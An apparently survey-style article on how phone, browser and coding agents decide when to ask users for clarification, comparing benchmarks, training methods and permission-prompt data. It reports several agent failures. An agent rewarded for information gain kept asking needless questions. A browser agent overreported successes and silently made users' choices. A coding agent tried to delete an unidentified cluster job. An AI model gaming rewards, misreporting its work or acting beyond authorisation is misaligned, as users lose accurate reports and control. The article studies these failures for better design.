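The agent in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* has two actions for involving the user, where VeriOS has one. It uses "clarify" when the instruction has several readings, and "call_user" when the next step has a consequence that the user should accept personally, such as a payment or a deletion. On the settings page, it would use "clarify" for the instruction "click Delete" and "call_user" at the confirmation dialog. The agent learns when to use each action from supervised examples, and reinforcement learning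 then includes a penalty for differing too much from the supervised model.

BlueLM-GUI succeeded on 87.4% of vivo's own benchmark of 150 phone tasks, nearly 40% of which require the agent to stop and consult the user. The best closed model got 82.3%, a difference of about eight tasks. BlueLM-GUI and Qwen3.8-Max perform about equally well on AndroidWorld, at 84.9% and 85.3%, but Qwen3.8-Max got only 64.2% on vivo's tasks, which suggests that an agent can be good at operating a phone without knowing when to stop. However, vivo reports a single success rate, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from questions and how much from refusals or harder tasks. vivo also chose the mix of tasks partly from its own models' earlier failures, which may favour an agent that it trained to fix them.

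### Examples first, rewards second

Reinforcement learning helped VeriOS little but helped *InquireMobile* (Ai, Bu and colleagues, 2025) a lot, though only after the model had trained on supervised examples. The InquireMobile team collected 80,345 screenshots from people using real phones and found 975 in which an agent should involve the user. GPT-4o wrote a reason and a question for each, and annotators corrected them. The team added 3,000 ordinary steps so that the model would keep its general skills.

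In the first stage, Qwen2.5-VL-3B learned to imitate these examples. In the second, it produced four responses to each, and a program scored them with fixed rules. A response earned 1 point for the right format (or lost 1 for a wrong one), 1 for the right type of action, and up to 1 for the details. A click earned the details point if it landed in the annotated box. A question's details score depended on how many words and phrases it shared with the reference question.

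The table shows results on 190 tasks that the agents carried out on phones and an emulator. A question counts as correct if it comes at an appropriate moment.

| Training | Correct questions | Tasks completed | User satisfaction (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.10 |
| Examples only | 27.9% | 2.2% | 1.45 |
| Rewards only | 5.3% | 5.8% | 1.45 |
| Examples, then rewards | 52.6% | 7.9% | 2.25 |

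Training with rewards alone probably failed because the model asked too few questions to reward. If a model asks 3% of the time, about 89% of its groups of four responses contain no question, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. Training on examples alone got the model to ask, but too often. Ai and colleagues found that this version often requested confirmation when the user wanted it to carry on, and people who rated it complained of redundant questions. Adding rewards after the examples reduced these questions, because asking at a step where the reference action is a click loses the points for both action type and details.

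The scoring rules imply a threshold for asking. Let a be the probability that the reference action is a question, and suppose that a typical question shares enough words with the reference to earn 0.3. Excluding the point for format, asking earns 1.3a on average and an accurate click earns 2(1 − a), so asking scores higher only when a is above 0.61. This threshold is the same for opening a menu and for sending money, whereas the cost rule would make it much lower for sending money. The word-matching also penalises good questions that are worded differently from the reference. For example, "Which label should I remove?" and "Do you mean 'bug' or 'question'?" serve the same purpose but share no words.

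Task completion stayed at only 7.9%, which Ai and colleagues attribute partly to misplaced clicks and poor knowledge of apps. For a model this small, asking better questions solved only one of many problems.

### Rewarding what the answer changes

All the supervised methods above depend on someone marking where a question belongs. Another option is to score each question by its result, such as how much the agent learns from the answer, but an agent can exploit this measure. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a text agent that was rewarded for information gained and soon kept asking whether the user had anything to add. The cooperative simulated user revealed another part of the request each time. Training with a stricter simulated user fixed this.

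Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, reward the effect on the task instead. They give the example of two flights with the same airline and different arrival times. Asking which airline the user prefers yields information but can't affect the choice, while asking about an arrival deadline can settle it. For a conversation so far h and a possible question z, they define the question's value as

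g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h),

where Q is the average score if the agent asks z and then continues, and V is the average score if it simply continues. The scores include any charge that the benchmark makes for questions.

To estimate g, a program restarts the task several times from the same point, with the same hidden user goal, and compares runs that begin with a given question to runs that don't. A small model called the controller learns to predict the difference, and the agent learns from the same runs. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value from a fixed menu, and that question is asked only if its value is above zero. Otherwise the agent continues the task and may still ask its own questions.

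The method suits duplicate controls, although nobody has yet tried it on them. If the user is equally likely to mean any of three labels, guessing succeeds one time in three and asking succeeds every time. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, asking is worth about 0.57. If two Delete links both remove "bug", the agent succeeds without asking, so asking is worth −0.1 and the controller learns not to ask. Nobody has to mark duplicates as harmless or harmful, because the task results reflect the difference. Scoring would have to check which label was deleted and penalize an irreversible loss more than an ordinary failure.

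The value of a question also changes during training. An agent needs fewer answers as it gets better at reading the history, but gains more from each answer as it gets better at using them. The team therefore keeps updating the controller. Freezing it after its initial training lowered scores by 1.3 to 6.7 points in the six settings where they tested this.

With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT scored 63.7% on travel-planning conversations, compared with 50.5% for supervised training, the best alternative. On IN3, which tests whether an agent asks about vague instructions and proceeds with complete ones, it was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5%. The agent kept much of the gain without the controller, still scoring 59.5% on travel planning. But in another test, CLEAT resolved every missing point in only 34.9% of tasks, so it often stopped asking too soon.

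These are text tasks with simulated users. The method would be hard to move to screens because it needs several runs from an identical starting point. A conversation is easy to restart, but vivo notes that it can't restore the real phones it trains on to an earlier state. Software in a resettable test environment would be a better place to start.

### Which control, or which detail

| Agent | What training rewards | What limits needless questions | What the questions concern |
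|---|---|---|---|
| Navi-plus | Matching a recording with an inserted question | Recorded steps that need no question | A missing task detail |
| MAI-UI | Matching recorded runs, then completing tasks | A penalty for repeated actions | A missing task detail |
| VeriOS | The right type of screen, question and action | Normal screens in the data; one question per step | Choices, missing details, pop-ups, sensitive actions |
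| InquireMobile | The right type of action, and words close to the reference question | Points lost for asking when the reference is a click | Mostly confirmation, logins, payments and deletions |
| BlueLM-GUI | Progress, few steps and a judge's rating of each step | The charge for extra steps | Unclear instructions; risky actions |
| CLEAT | Success on the task | The controller prompts a question only if its predicted value is above zero, though the agent can still ask on its own | Unstated goals and preferences, in text tasks |

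Most of these questions are about what the user wants from the task or whether the agent may proceed. Few are about which of several controls the user means. An agent can often spot a missing delivery method from an empty form, but it notices duplicate controls only if it compares everything on the screen with the instruction. Learning to ask about missing information may therefore not help it much with duplicate controls. VeriOS's results are consistent with this, since it scored much lower on several choices than on missing information, though its test set is small.

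The method from *Navi-plus* could supply the missing examples. A program could take "click the Delete link beside 'bug'", delete the last two words, and insert the question "Which label?" before the click. The Gitea instructions that Yuan and colleagues collected would add examples of when to ask and when to click. In 301 of them, the copies of the target have different outcomes, so the agent should ask unless the history shows which copy the user means. It can click without asking in the 193 where the copies have the same outcome. Without this second group, an agent could learn to ask whenever it sees two links with the same text.

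Such training would also need a test that reports needless questions separately. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) reports separate asking rates for ambiguous and clear requests, using text questions. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, also separates details that the agent could find in the user's history from those that only the user knows. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants with varying limits on the number of questions, then tests them with real users, measuring both the burden on users and the quality of the result.

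## What to ask, and what asking demands of the user

An agent that has found the three Delete links and decided to ask still has to word the question well, or it may not learn which label to delete.

### Three ways to ask about the same links

The table compares three ways to ask which label "click Delete" refers to.

| The agent's question | What the user must know to answer | What a one-word answer settles |
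|---|---|---|
| "Which one?" | That there are three links, and how to tell them apart | Everything or nothing, depending on the word |
| "Should I click the second link?" | Which label is second on the agent's screen | "Yes" settles it, but "no" leaves two links |
| "Delete the label 'bug', 'question' or 'duplicate'?" | Which label they want to remove | Everything |

A user who is looking at the page can easily answer "Which one?", but people often give an agent a task and turn to something else, so they have to find the right window and read it before they can reply. "Should I click the second link?" identifies the target by its position, which a user who thinks in labels has no reason to know. Asking about one link at a time is also slow, taking 1.67 questions on average if the three labels are equally likely.

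The last question uses names that the user may well have chosen, and each name makes clear what will disappear. Other choices need an explanation of their effects. For example, if the buttons in the dialog about closed issues read "All" and "Active", a question that only repeats those words makes the user look at the screen to understand them. The agent can avoid this by asking, "Remove 'bug' from closed issues too, or only from open ones?"

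A list of options should also let the user give another answer, because the agent may have overlooked a link. If the page has forty labels, the agent would do better to ask the user for the name than to list them all.

### Numbers next to the controls

People who operate their devices by voice ran into duplicate controls before today's agents existed. According to *Use Voice Access commands*, Google's help page for its Android voice control app, the app asks "Which one?" if a command could affect more than one item on the screen, and the user says a number. Google's example is a screen with two "Options" menus. A user who isn't sure what a number refers to can ask "What is 7?", and saying "Cancel" drops the command. The BBC's *Assistive technology guide, Voice Access on Android testing steps* describes the same behaviour for links with identical text.

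In Apple's version, Voice Control, "Show numbers" puts a number on every item the user can click, and numbers appear in menus automatically (*Voice Control*, 2019). The current *Get started with Voice Control on Mac* also offers names or a numbered grid. Neither document mentions duplicates, but an Apple support article quoted in a reply in the forum thread *why are numbers appearing on my desk top* (Bradshaw, 2025) says that numbers also appear wherever items share a name. Bradshaw had asked how to get rid of the numbers, so they evidently need some explanation. The comparison table *Differences between voice control software* lists numbering as the answer to duplicate names in Dragon NaturallySpeaking and Windows Speech Recognition too.

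When the links are numbered, "Which one?" is a good question if the user can see the screen. A user who can't see it won't know which link "2" refers to, and the number doesn't show anyone what the link will do. Google later added text labels to Voice Access. *Use Voice Access to control your Android device with your voice* explains that these labels are easier to remember and reuse.

The rule in the BBC guide also depends only on the text. If two links both deleted "bug", they would get numbers, and the user would have to choose between identical results. An agent that knows what the links do could skip that question. For the three labels, it could read out the names with the numbers.

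### Choices the user never hears about

Numbers on a screen don't help someone who can't see them, and such a user may not know there was a choice. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people a modified version of TaxyAI, an open-source browser agent, for a week. The participants made 638 requests, 576 of which were possible on the websites.

The agent reported finishing 484 of these tasks but had done only 189 correctly. In 113 cases it simply failed, and in the other 182 it made a choice that belonged to the user. In 107 of those 182, the request left out a detail such as a travel date, and in the other 75, several options fit equally well. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several products tied for the lowest price but had different flavours and ratings, and the agent put one in the basket without mentioning the others.

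In interviews, Peng and colleagues found that participants hadn't known about the other options in 95% of the ambiguous cases. It isn't clear what this is a percentage of, because the interviews covered three ambiguous tasks for each of the four people, and no whole number out of 12 comes to 95%. Still, the finding is plausible. A screen reader presents a page one piece at a time, so a user who can't see three bottles side by side has to search for the other two. A user who doesn't search depends on the agent's report, and 61% of the reports of success in this study were wrong.

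### How Morae decides to pause

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent meant to stop at such choices. It uses GPT-4o, which receives a screenshot and a simplified version of the page's code. At each step, the model does the following:

1. It plans its next actions and picks out the critical ones, which apply the user's conditions or reveal details it needs to judge whether there is a choice. For the sparkling water, it sorts the products by price.
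2. It writes questions to itself, such as whether several options meet the request or whether a word like "best" is undefined. It answers each with "yes", "no", "unanswerable and proceed" or "not important and proceed".
3. It checks whether it has recorded enough about the options for the user to make an informed choice.

Morae completes the critical actions first. It then carries on if no answer in the second step is "yes". If any answer is "yes", Morae pauses to ask the user when the recorded details are sufficient, and gathers more details when they are not.

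If the agent sorts by price before asking, its question covers only the sweetened sparkling waters tied for the lowest price, rather than every one in the shop.

When Morae pauses, it plays a distinctive tone and builds a small form with radio buttons or text fields, under headings that screen reader users can jump between. It also points out any default values. Someone who asked for the fastest flight can then fill in the date, ticket type and class in one interruption instead of three.

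### What the pauses achieved

Peng and colleagues tested the method on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which required a pause. An agent succeeded on those only if it paused at exactly the step the annotators had marked, and on the rest only if it finished without pausing. Each agent tried every task three times. The first three rows show simpler versions of Morae that use the same model.

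| Agent | Success, pause needed | Success, no pause needed | Precision of pauses | Recall of pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to pause when a choice is unclear | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Checks its questions, written once at the start | 32.3% | 25.0% | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| Writes new questions at every step, without planning | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
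| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

Simply telling the model to pause did little. Asking questions at every step helped identify many more of the choices but often led to interruptions that came too early. Planning fixed much of that, but about four in ten of Morae's pauses were still premature or unnecessary.

Morae's overall success rate was 55.2%, against 53.1% for Operator, but this lead depends on the mix of tasks. Based on the table's figures, Morae leads only if more than about 42% of tasks need a pause. In the field study, annotators found an unsettled choice in 32% of the feasible tasks, and with that mix Operator would lead by about 54% to 51%. Success rates also count a needless pause and a silent wrong choice as equally bad, although a user can dismiss the pause in seconds and may never discover the wrong choice.

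Ten other people, seven totally blind and three legally blind, then compared Morae with TaxyAI and Operator. In two-hour video calls, they used the agents for nine tasks on the Target shopping site, Google Calendar and Google Docs. The table gives averages.

| | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preference | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
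| Completion time in seconds | 56 | 87 | 129 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, although it took 50% longer than Operator. Their choices also varied more with Morae, where the entropy of the chosen options was 1.58, compared with 0.86 for Operator and 0.22 for TaxyAI. If these figures are in bits, 1.58 corresponds to an even split among three options, while 0.22 means nearly everyone ended up with the same one.

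Morae's better results can't be attributed to the pauses alone. Morae also played sounds for clicks and typing, confirmed results, and ran in the participants' own browser, where their screen readers worked. Operator streamed pictures of a remote browser, which made its results hard to check. The nine tasks also came from the set Peng and colleagues had used for their technical test.

Participants differed in how often they wanted the agent to pause. One was comfortable letting it proceed alone but thought others would want more interruptions, and suggested a setting for this. Another wanted to know how confident the agent was in the options it suggested.

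### What blind desktop users wanted

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) followed eight blind people for three weeks as they used an agent in their everyday work. The participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 Windows programs. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, fully completed 52.5% of the commands and partly completed another 34.3%.

In interviews, participants wanted the agent to explain what it planned to do, ask for missing information and check its assumptions. They particularly wanted it to confirm actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting content or changing settings. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," one said.

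Sometimes users wanted only information, such as where they were, which options were available or how a program was organised, so they could do the task themselves. For such a user, "there are three labels, each with its own Delete link" may be a complete answer.

The recorded failures show why they were cautious. In one case, the agent wrongly reported that Word had no option for custom margins. A sighted user can check this by glancing at the menu, but a screen-reader user has to move through it item by item. In another case, the agent kept adding new sheets in Excel because it did not recognise that it had finished.

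Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, so the study contains little evidence about the riskiest tasks. The interviews also record what people said they wanted, but they don't show how carefully the same people would read confirmations after seeing dozens of them.

### Approval by habit

The best evidence on what asking demands of users comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that this kept users from starting a long task and walking away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

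Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the approval rate at 97%. A high rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. The article also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt with a clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

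The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so people protecting their own files may do better. But low stakes don't easily explain why testers got worse as the session went on. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference must be because a plan contains more to disagree with, but the gap still suggests that people read a proposal when it comes rarely and concerns something they have an opinion about.

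When prompts come too often, people switch them off. By June 2026, 62% of users had either bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. A question about a trivial step can therefore do more harm than interrupting the user, because it makes them less likely to read the next question.

### "May I?" and "which one?"

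An agent uses a permission prompt to get approval for an action and a clarification question to find out what the user meant. If the agent asks "May I click Delete?" and the user says yes, the agent has permission to delete a label, but the user still hasn't said which one.

"Delete the label 'bug'?" can settle both, but only if the user reads it. Suppose the agent has guessed "bug" from three equally likely labels. The user approves every correct guess and, like the testers, also approves 86.4% of the wrong ones. After a yes, the probability that "bug" is right is

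(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.864) = 0.37.

The user's approval raises the chance that the agent chose the right label only from 33% to 37%. The real gain should be larger, because people probably notice a wrong label more often than they notice a dangerous shell command. Asking "'bug', 'question' or 'duplicate'?" avoids much of the problem, because the user can't answer it with a reflexive yes.

In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user told Claude Code to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation but had not identified that job, which might have belonged to someone else. The automatic check is designed to block such guesses.

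The check can also misjudge consent. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said earlier for consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

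### When deployed agents ask, confirm or hand over

The automatic check, called auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. A second model reviews the riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval, or stops if it is running without a user interface. For a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

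The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the results of those commands. This keeps malicious text on a web page from influencing it. But, as Anthropic acknowledges, if the user never named a job, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up. On the settings page, a reviewer built this way couldn't check whether "bug" was the only label or one of three.

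In their field study, Peng and colleagues used a safety prompt that requires a browser agent to ask for confirmation before the final step of a purchase, deletion or message, and to let the user take over for tests that check for a human. The prompt forbids asking for confirmation before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to the basket, and it has no rule for cases where several products fit equally well. An agent could follow the prompt, put one of several equally cheap flavoured waters in the basket, and then ask whether to buy it. The user could say yes without learning about the other flavours.

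In Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, as quoted by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), get diagnostic information (21%) or clarify a vague request (13%).

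These figures include only the questions Claude asked, not the choices it made silently, which participants in the Morae field study rarely discovered.

Experienced users also rely more on Claude to raise the question. According to a summary of the same data by CFA UK, a professional body for investment analysts, new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. In those sessions, no permission prompt appears before a deletion, so if Claude doesn't ask which label to delete, the wrong one disappears unless the user is watching.

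## How much clarification improves whole tasks

Asking the user a question is worth the interruption only if the answer changes the outcome of the task. Several teams have measured this by giving agents tasks with missing details and comparing how many they complete with and without the answers. The reported gains range from 0 to 100 percentage points, and much of that variation comes from how each team built its test.

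### A burger order at four levels of clarity

*AmbiBench*, the phone benchmark with the cola example, has 240 tasks in 25 apps. Its team listed everything the user wants, then wrote instructions that include different amounts of that list. In one case, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's with a medium Coke Zero and no ice.

| Level | What the agent is told |
|---|---|
| Detailed | Everything on the list, plus the steps through the app |
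| Standard | Everything on the list, but no steps |
| Incomplete | To order a Filet-O-Fish meal in the McDonald's app |
| Ambiguous | To order a hamburger meal |

GPT-5 plays the user and answers questions from the list, but only on the 108 tasks at the two vaguer levels. At the clearer levels, GPT-5 tells the agent to decide for itself. A task counts as completed only if the agent meets every requirement. The benchmark also measures information gain, the share of missing details that the agent recovers through valid questions.

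| Agent | Can ask | Tasks completed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy (GPT-4o with Gemini 3 Flash) | Yes | 40.4% | 17.7% |
| AutoGLM | No | 35.4% | – |
| Fairy (GPT-4o with UI-TARS-7B) | Yes | 29.2% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-7B | Yes | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| MobileAgentV2 (GPT-4o) | No | 20.4% | – |
| AppAgent (GPT-4o) | No | 10.8% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 10.0% | 2.4% |

AutoGLM completed 65.2% of the Detailed tasks but none of the Ambiguous ones, and MobileAgentV2 also completed none of the Ambiguous tasks. But being able to ask for clarification did little to help agents that seldom asked. Qwen3-VL-8B recovered almost none of the missing information and finished last, and even the best agent recovered less than a fifth of it.

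The team then took the Incomplete tasks that the better version of Fairy had solved and reran them with asking switched off. Fairy solved none of them, and the share of requirements met fell to 23.8%. The experiment probably covered only 11 tasks, since Fairy had solved 26.2% of the Incomplete tasks and the published counts fit 11 out of 42.

### Hidden choices that defeat guessing

The fall to zero follows almost directly from the design. The team set every detail that an instruction might omit to something other than the app's default, so that agents couldn't succeed by accepting the defaults. If the app preselects Coke, for example, the user wants Coke Zero.

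That is a sensible way to test whether an agent asks, but it exaggerates how much asking would help real users, who often want the default. Suppose an instruction omits two choices, and users want the default 60% of the time for each. An agent that never asks would satisfy 36% of those users, but in this benchmark it would satisfy none. In *Navi-plus*, where each recorded task lost one detail, success fell by less than a third.

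The benchmark also provides little evidence about ambiguity between controls. If an agent asks "Should I click?", the simulated user tells it to decide for itself, and the judging model marks the question as a violation. That is right for most clicks. But on the settings page, "Should I click the link beside 'bug'?" sounds like a question about operating the app when it is about what the user wants. An agent would have to ask which label to remove and name the labels, because the judging model also penalises "Which one?" when the agent offers no options.

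Chen and colleagues' tests with camera wearers come closer to measuring how agents handle several possible targets. In 28 of their tasks, the request fits several objects in view, which differ in position, order of appearance, or a visible feature such as colour. Whatever the agent asks first, it gets the same prepared reply, which identifies the intended object without naming the product on the website. Qwen3.5-27B did better on these tasks than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, although it did worse overall, so the agent that is better at operating websites isn't always better at working out what the user meant. But an agent can also pass by guessing, and because the reply is fixed, a badly worded question works as well as a good one.

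### Clearer instructions on OSWorld

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested how much perfect information would help on a desktop. They ran each of OSWorld's 361 tasks three times and measured the share that an agent solved all three times. GPT-5 then read each task's scoring code and added to the instruction any details that the code checked but the instruction left unclear.

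In two further settings, an agent that failed could try again up to five times. In one, the agent learned only that the attempt had failed. In the other, a simulated user who knew what the scoring code required explained what was wrong.

| Tasks solved in all three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instruction | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
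| Retries, told only of the failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries, with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Retries with feedback raised scores the most, but at least half of the gain came from having more attempts. For GPT-5, retries without an explanation added 10.3 points, and the explanation added another 7.5. The figures were 5.6 and 3.8 for Claude, and 13.9 and 13.8 for Kimi.

No agent asked a question in any of these settings. The clarified instructions arrived before the work began, without taking up anyone's time, and the feedback came from someone who already knew that the run had failed. Such feedback comes too late if the user's "bug" label is already gone.

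Some of the clarifications settled a real ambiguity. When told to make Times New Roman the default font, GPT-5 changed the open document, but the task required changing the program's setting for all new documents. Kimi was told to add a note to a slide and added a comment instead of speaker notes. A short question would have resolved either ambiguity.

Other clarifications compensated for faults in the scoring. One user asked for "Dim screen when inactive" to be off, and Claude turned off dimming. The scoring code instead checked how long the computer waits before it counts as idle, so the feedback was to change that setting. In another task, the user wanted the addresses of five self-service machines, but the code accepted only three. When the instruction was rewritten to request three addresses, Claude went from failing all three runs to passing all three. A real user would still have said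 "five", so asking a question could not have produced that gain.

Rewriting an instruction to clarify it can also make the task easier. For a task about the AI researcher Yann LeCun's publications, the rewrite included the web address of his profile, so the agent could skip a search that had often gone wrong. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues checked for such side effects and corrected 25 instructions by hand, 20 because the rewrite had made the task impossible and five because it revealed too much. One rewrite had asked for a darker image when the user wanted a brighter one.

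The results with clarified instructions are therefore best read as an estimate of what perfect answers to an agent's questions could achieve, though they also reflect some repairs to the scoring. Even with clear instructions, GPT-5 failed at least once on 42.4% of the tasks. Cosmetic changes to the desktop, such as the wallpaper, cursor size and dock position, lowered Claude's result from 61.2% to 55.7%, almost as much as clear instructions raised it. Unclear wording was one of several causes of unreliability, and not obviously the largest for Claude.

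### How ambiguous the original instructions are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed every task in OSWorld and found many instructions ambiguous at first reading. A reasonable guess often matched the expected answer, but working out what the instruction meant was sometimes by far the hardest part of the task.

One instruction tells the agent to align the first text box on slide 3 to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. On two of the other slides it mentions, several boxes are grouped together, so "the first textbox" might also mean the whole group. One of the two reviewers considered the task fatally ambiguous, while the other guessed the expected reading. The reviewers noticed that people who knew the conventions for slides or code were less likely to find an instruction hopeless, which suggests that some apparent ambiguity is a lack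 of background knowledge.

It is hard to say how many tasks are ambiguous. Human testers solved 72% of the original tasks, so ambiguity caused them to fail at most 28%. Epoch AI infers that ambiguity affects no more than 28% of tasks, but the share could be higher because testers may have solved some ambiguous tasks by guessing correctly. These results also predate a July 2025 update that changed most of the instructions.

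Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. In one, the user wants a car from the 10th to the 11th, but the scoring code also requires an unstated time of noon on both days.

Newer models fail fewer tasks, so clarification can raise their scores less. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70.2% per run in the reliability study. A tenth of the tasks contain serious errors, so much of the remaining 14% of failures may be unrelated to users' wording, although some of those errors make tasks easier to pass. OSWorld 2.0 would be a better benchmark for repeating the experiment. Epoch AI describes it as 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, so a missing detail could spoil far more work.

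### What a question tool recovers

The agents in the reliability study received information without asking for it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions and measured whether the agents used it. The researchers took tasks that agents could usually do, at least in part, and had a language model remove one or two pieces of information from each. They then ran trials to see which removals made agents fail.

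This produced 285 tasks: 100 that use software tools, 100 that involve repairing code, and 85 versions of 13 office tasks. Only the office tasks involve a web browser, and agents can do much of the office work with commands and code. The table shows the percentage of tasks that an agent solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks and model | Full information | Details missing | Missing, with question tool | Attempts in which it asked |
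|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% |
| Tools, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% |
| Tools, Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% |
| Office, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5 | 31.8 | 38.9 | 48% |
| Office, GPT-5.2 | 61.5 | 33.8 | 40.3 | 87% |
| Office, Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2 | 31.8 | 36.0 | 32% |
| Code, GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81% |
| Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11% |
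| Code, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7 | 73 | 72 | 0% |

On the code tasks, the two models that seldom or never asked gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 recovered everything it had lost. On the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of its attempts but gained only 6.5 points, so either its questions missed what mattered or it couldn't use the answers. The full-information scores for the office tasks are only a rough guide, because they cover the 13 original tasks, some of which have more altered versions than others.

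The gains also depend on which tasks the researchers kept. In half of the altered tool tasks, agents had failed every trial without the missing information. Ordinary requests probably have fewer gaps this serious, so adding a question tool would probably gain a developer less than 31 points. Only about 12 tool tasks were missing a detail about context, such as the meaning of a term. All five models solved at least 75% of these without asking, and the question tool added two at most. This fits the evidence from *RealWebAssist* that agents can use context to resolve much of what looks unclear.

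### What the extra questions buy

GPT-5.2 burdened the user with about 14 questions for each additional tool task it solved, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked about six. A judging model found needless questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's attempts that included a question, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini asked too little in 31% of such attempts, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2.

Pu and colleagues also changed what the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. The table covers 300 attempts at tool tasks for each description. The gain is the increase in the average share of sub-goals reached, compared with having no question tool.

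| Description of the user | Questions | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting beside the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

With the busy user, Claude gained about 0.13 points per question. Going from 124 questions to 186 added 0.11 points per extra question, but going from 186 to 266 added only 0.03. These were separate runs, so the increments are approximate, but most of the gain came from fewer than half of the questions. Claude also seems to have been able to tell which questions mattered, since telling it to ask less reduced the number of questions proportionally more than the gain.

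The experiment doesn't account for how much each interruption disrupts the user. Under the cost rule, the extra 80 questions might be worthwhile for a user who is already waiting, but probably not for one who has to leave a meeting to answer them.

### Newer models, and rules that nobody mentioned

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 tasks that use the command line and software tools but no screen. Each task has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the rules are vague or missing. Every model ran in four different agent programs, for a total of 20,160 runs.

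The agents could ask for clarification but got no reply, so the value of an answer is an estimate. If C is 1 for a run that contains a question and 0 otherwise, J is the run's success, and F is the average success of the same agent on the complete version, then the estimated success is

(1 − C)J + CF.

An agent that asks anything relevant is treated as if it had received the complete instructions. With complete instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. The last column of the table divides the estimated gain by the drop in success that each gap caused.

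| What is unclear | Success | Estimated success with answers | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, vague | 25.0% | 31.6% | 13% |
| Goal, missing | 12.5% | 36.6% | 38% |
| Context, vague | 27.8% | 34.4% | 14% |
| Context, missing | 19.4% | 29.1% | 17% |
| Rules, vague | 33.7% | 36.8% | 7% |
| Rules, missing | 0.0% | 3.2% | 4% |

The estimate may overstate how much each question helps, since a real answer might cover only part of what was missing. The recovered shares are small because agents rarely asked.

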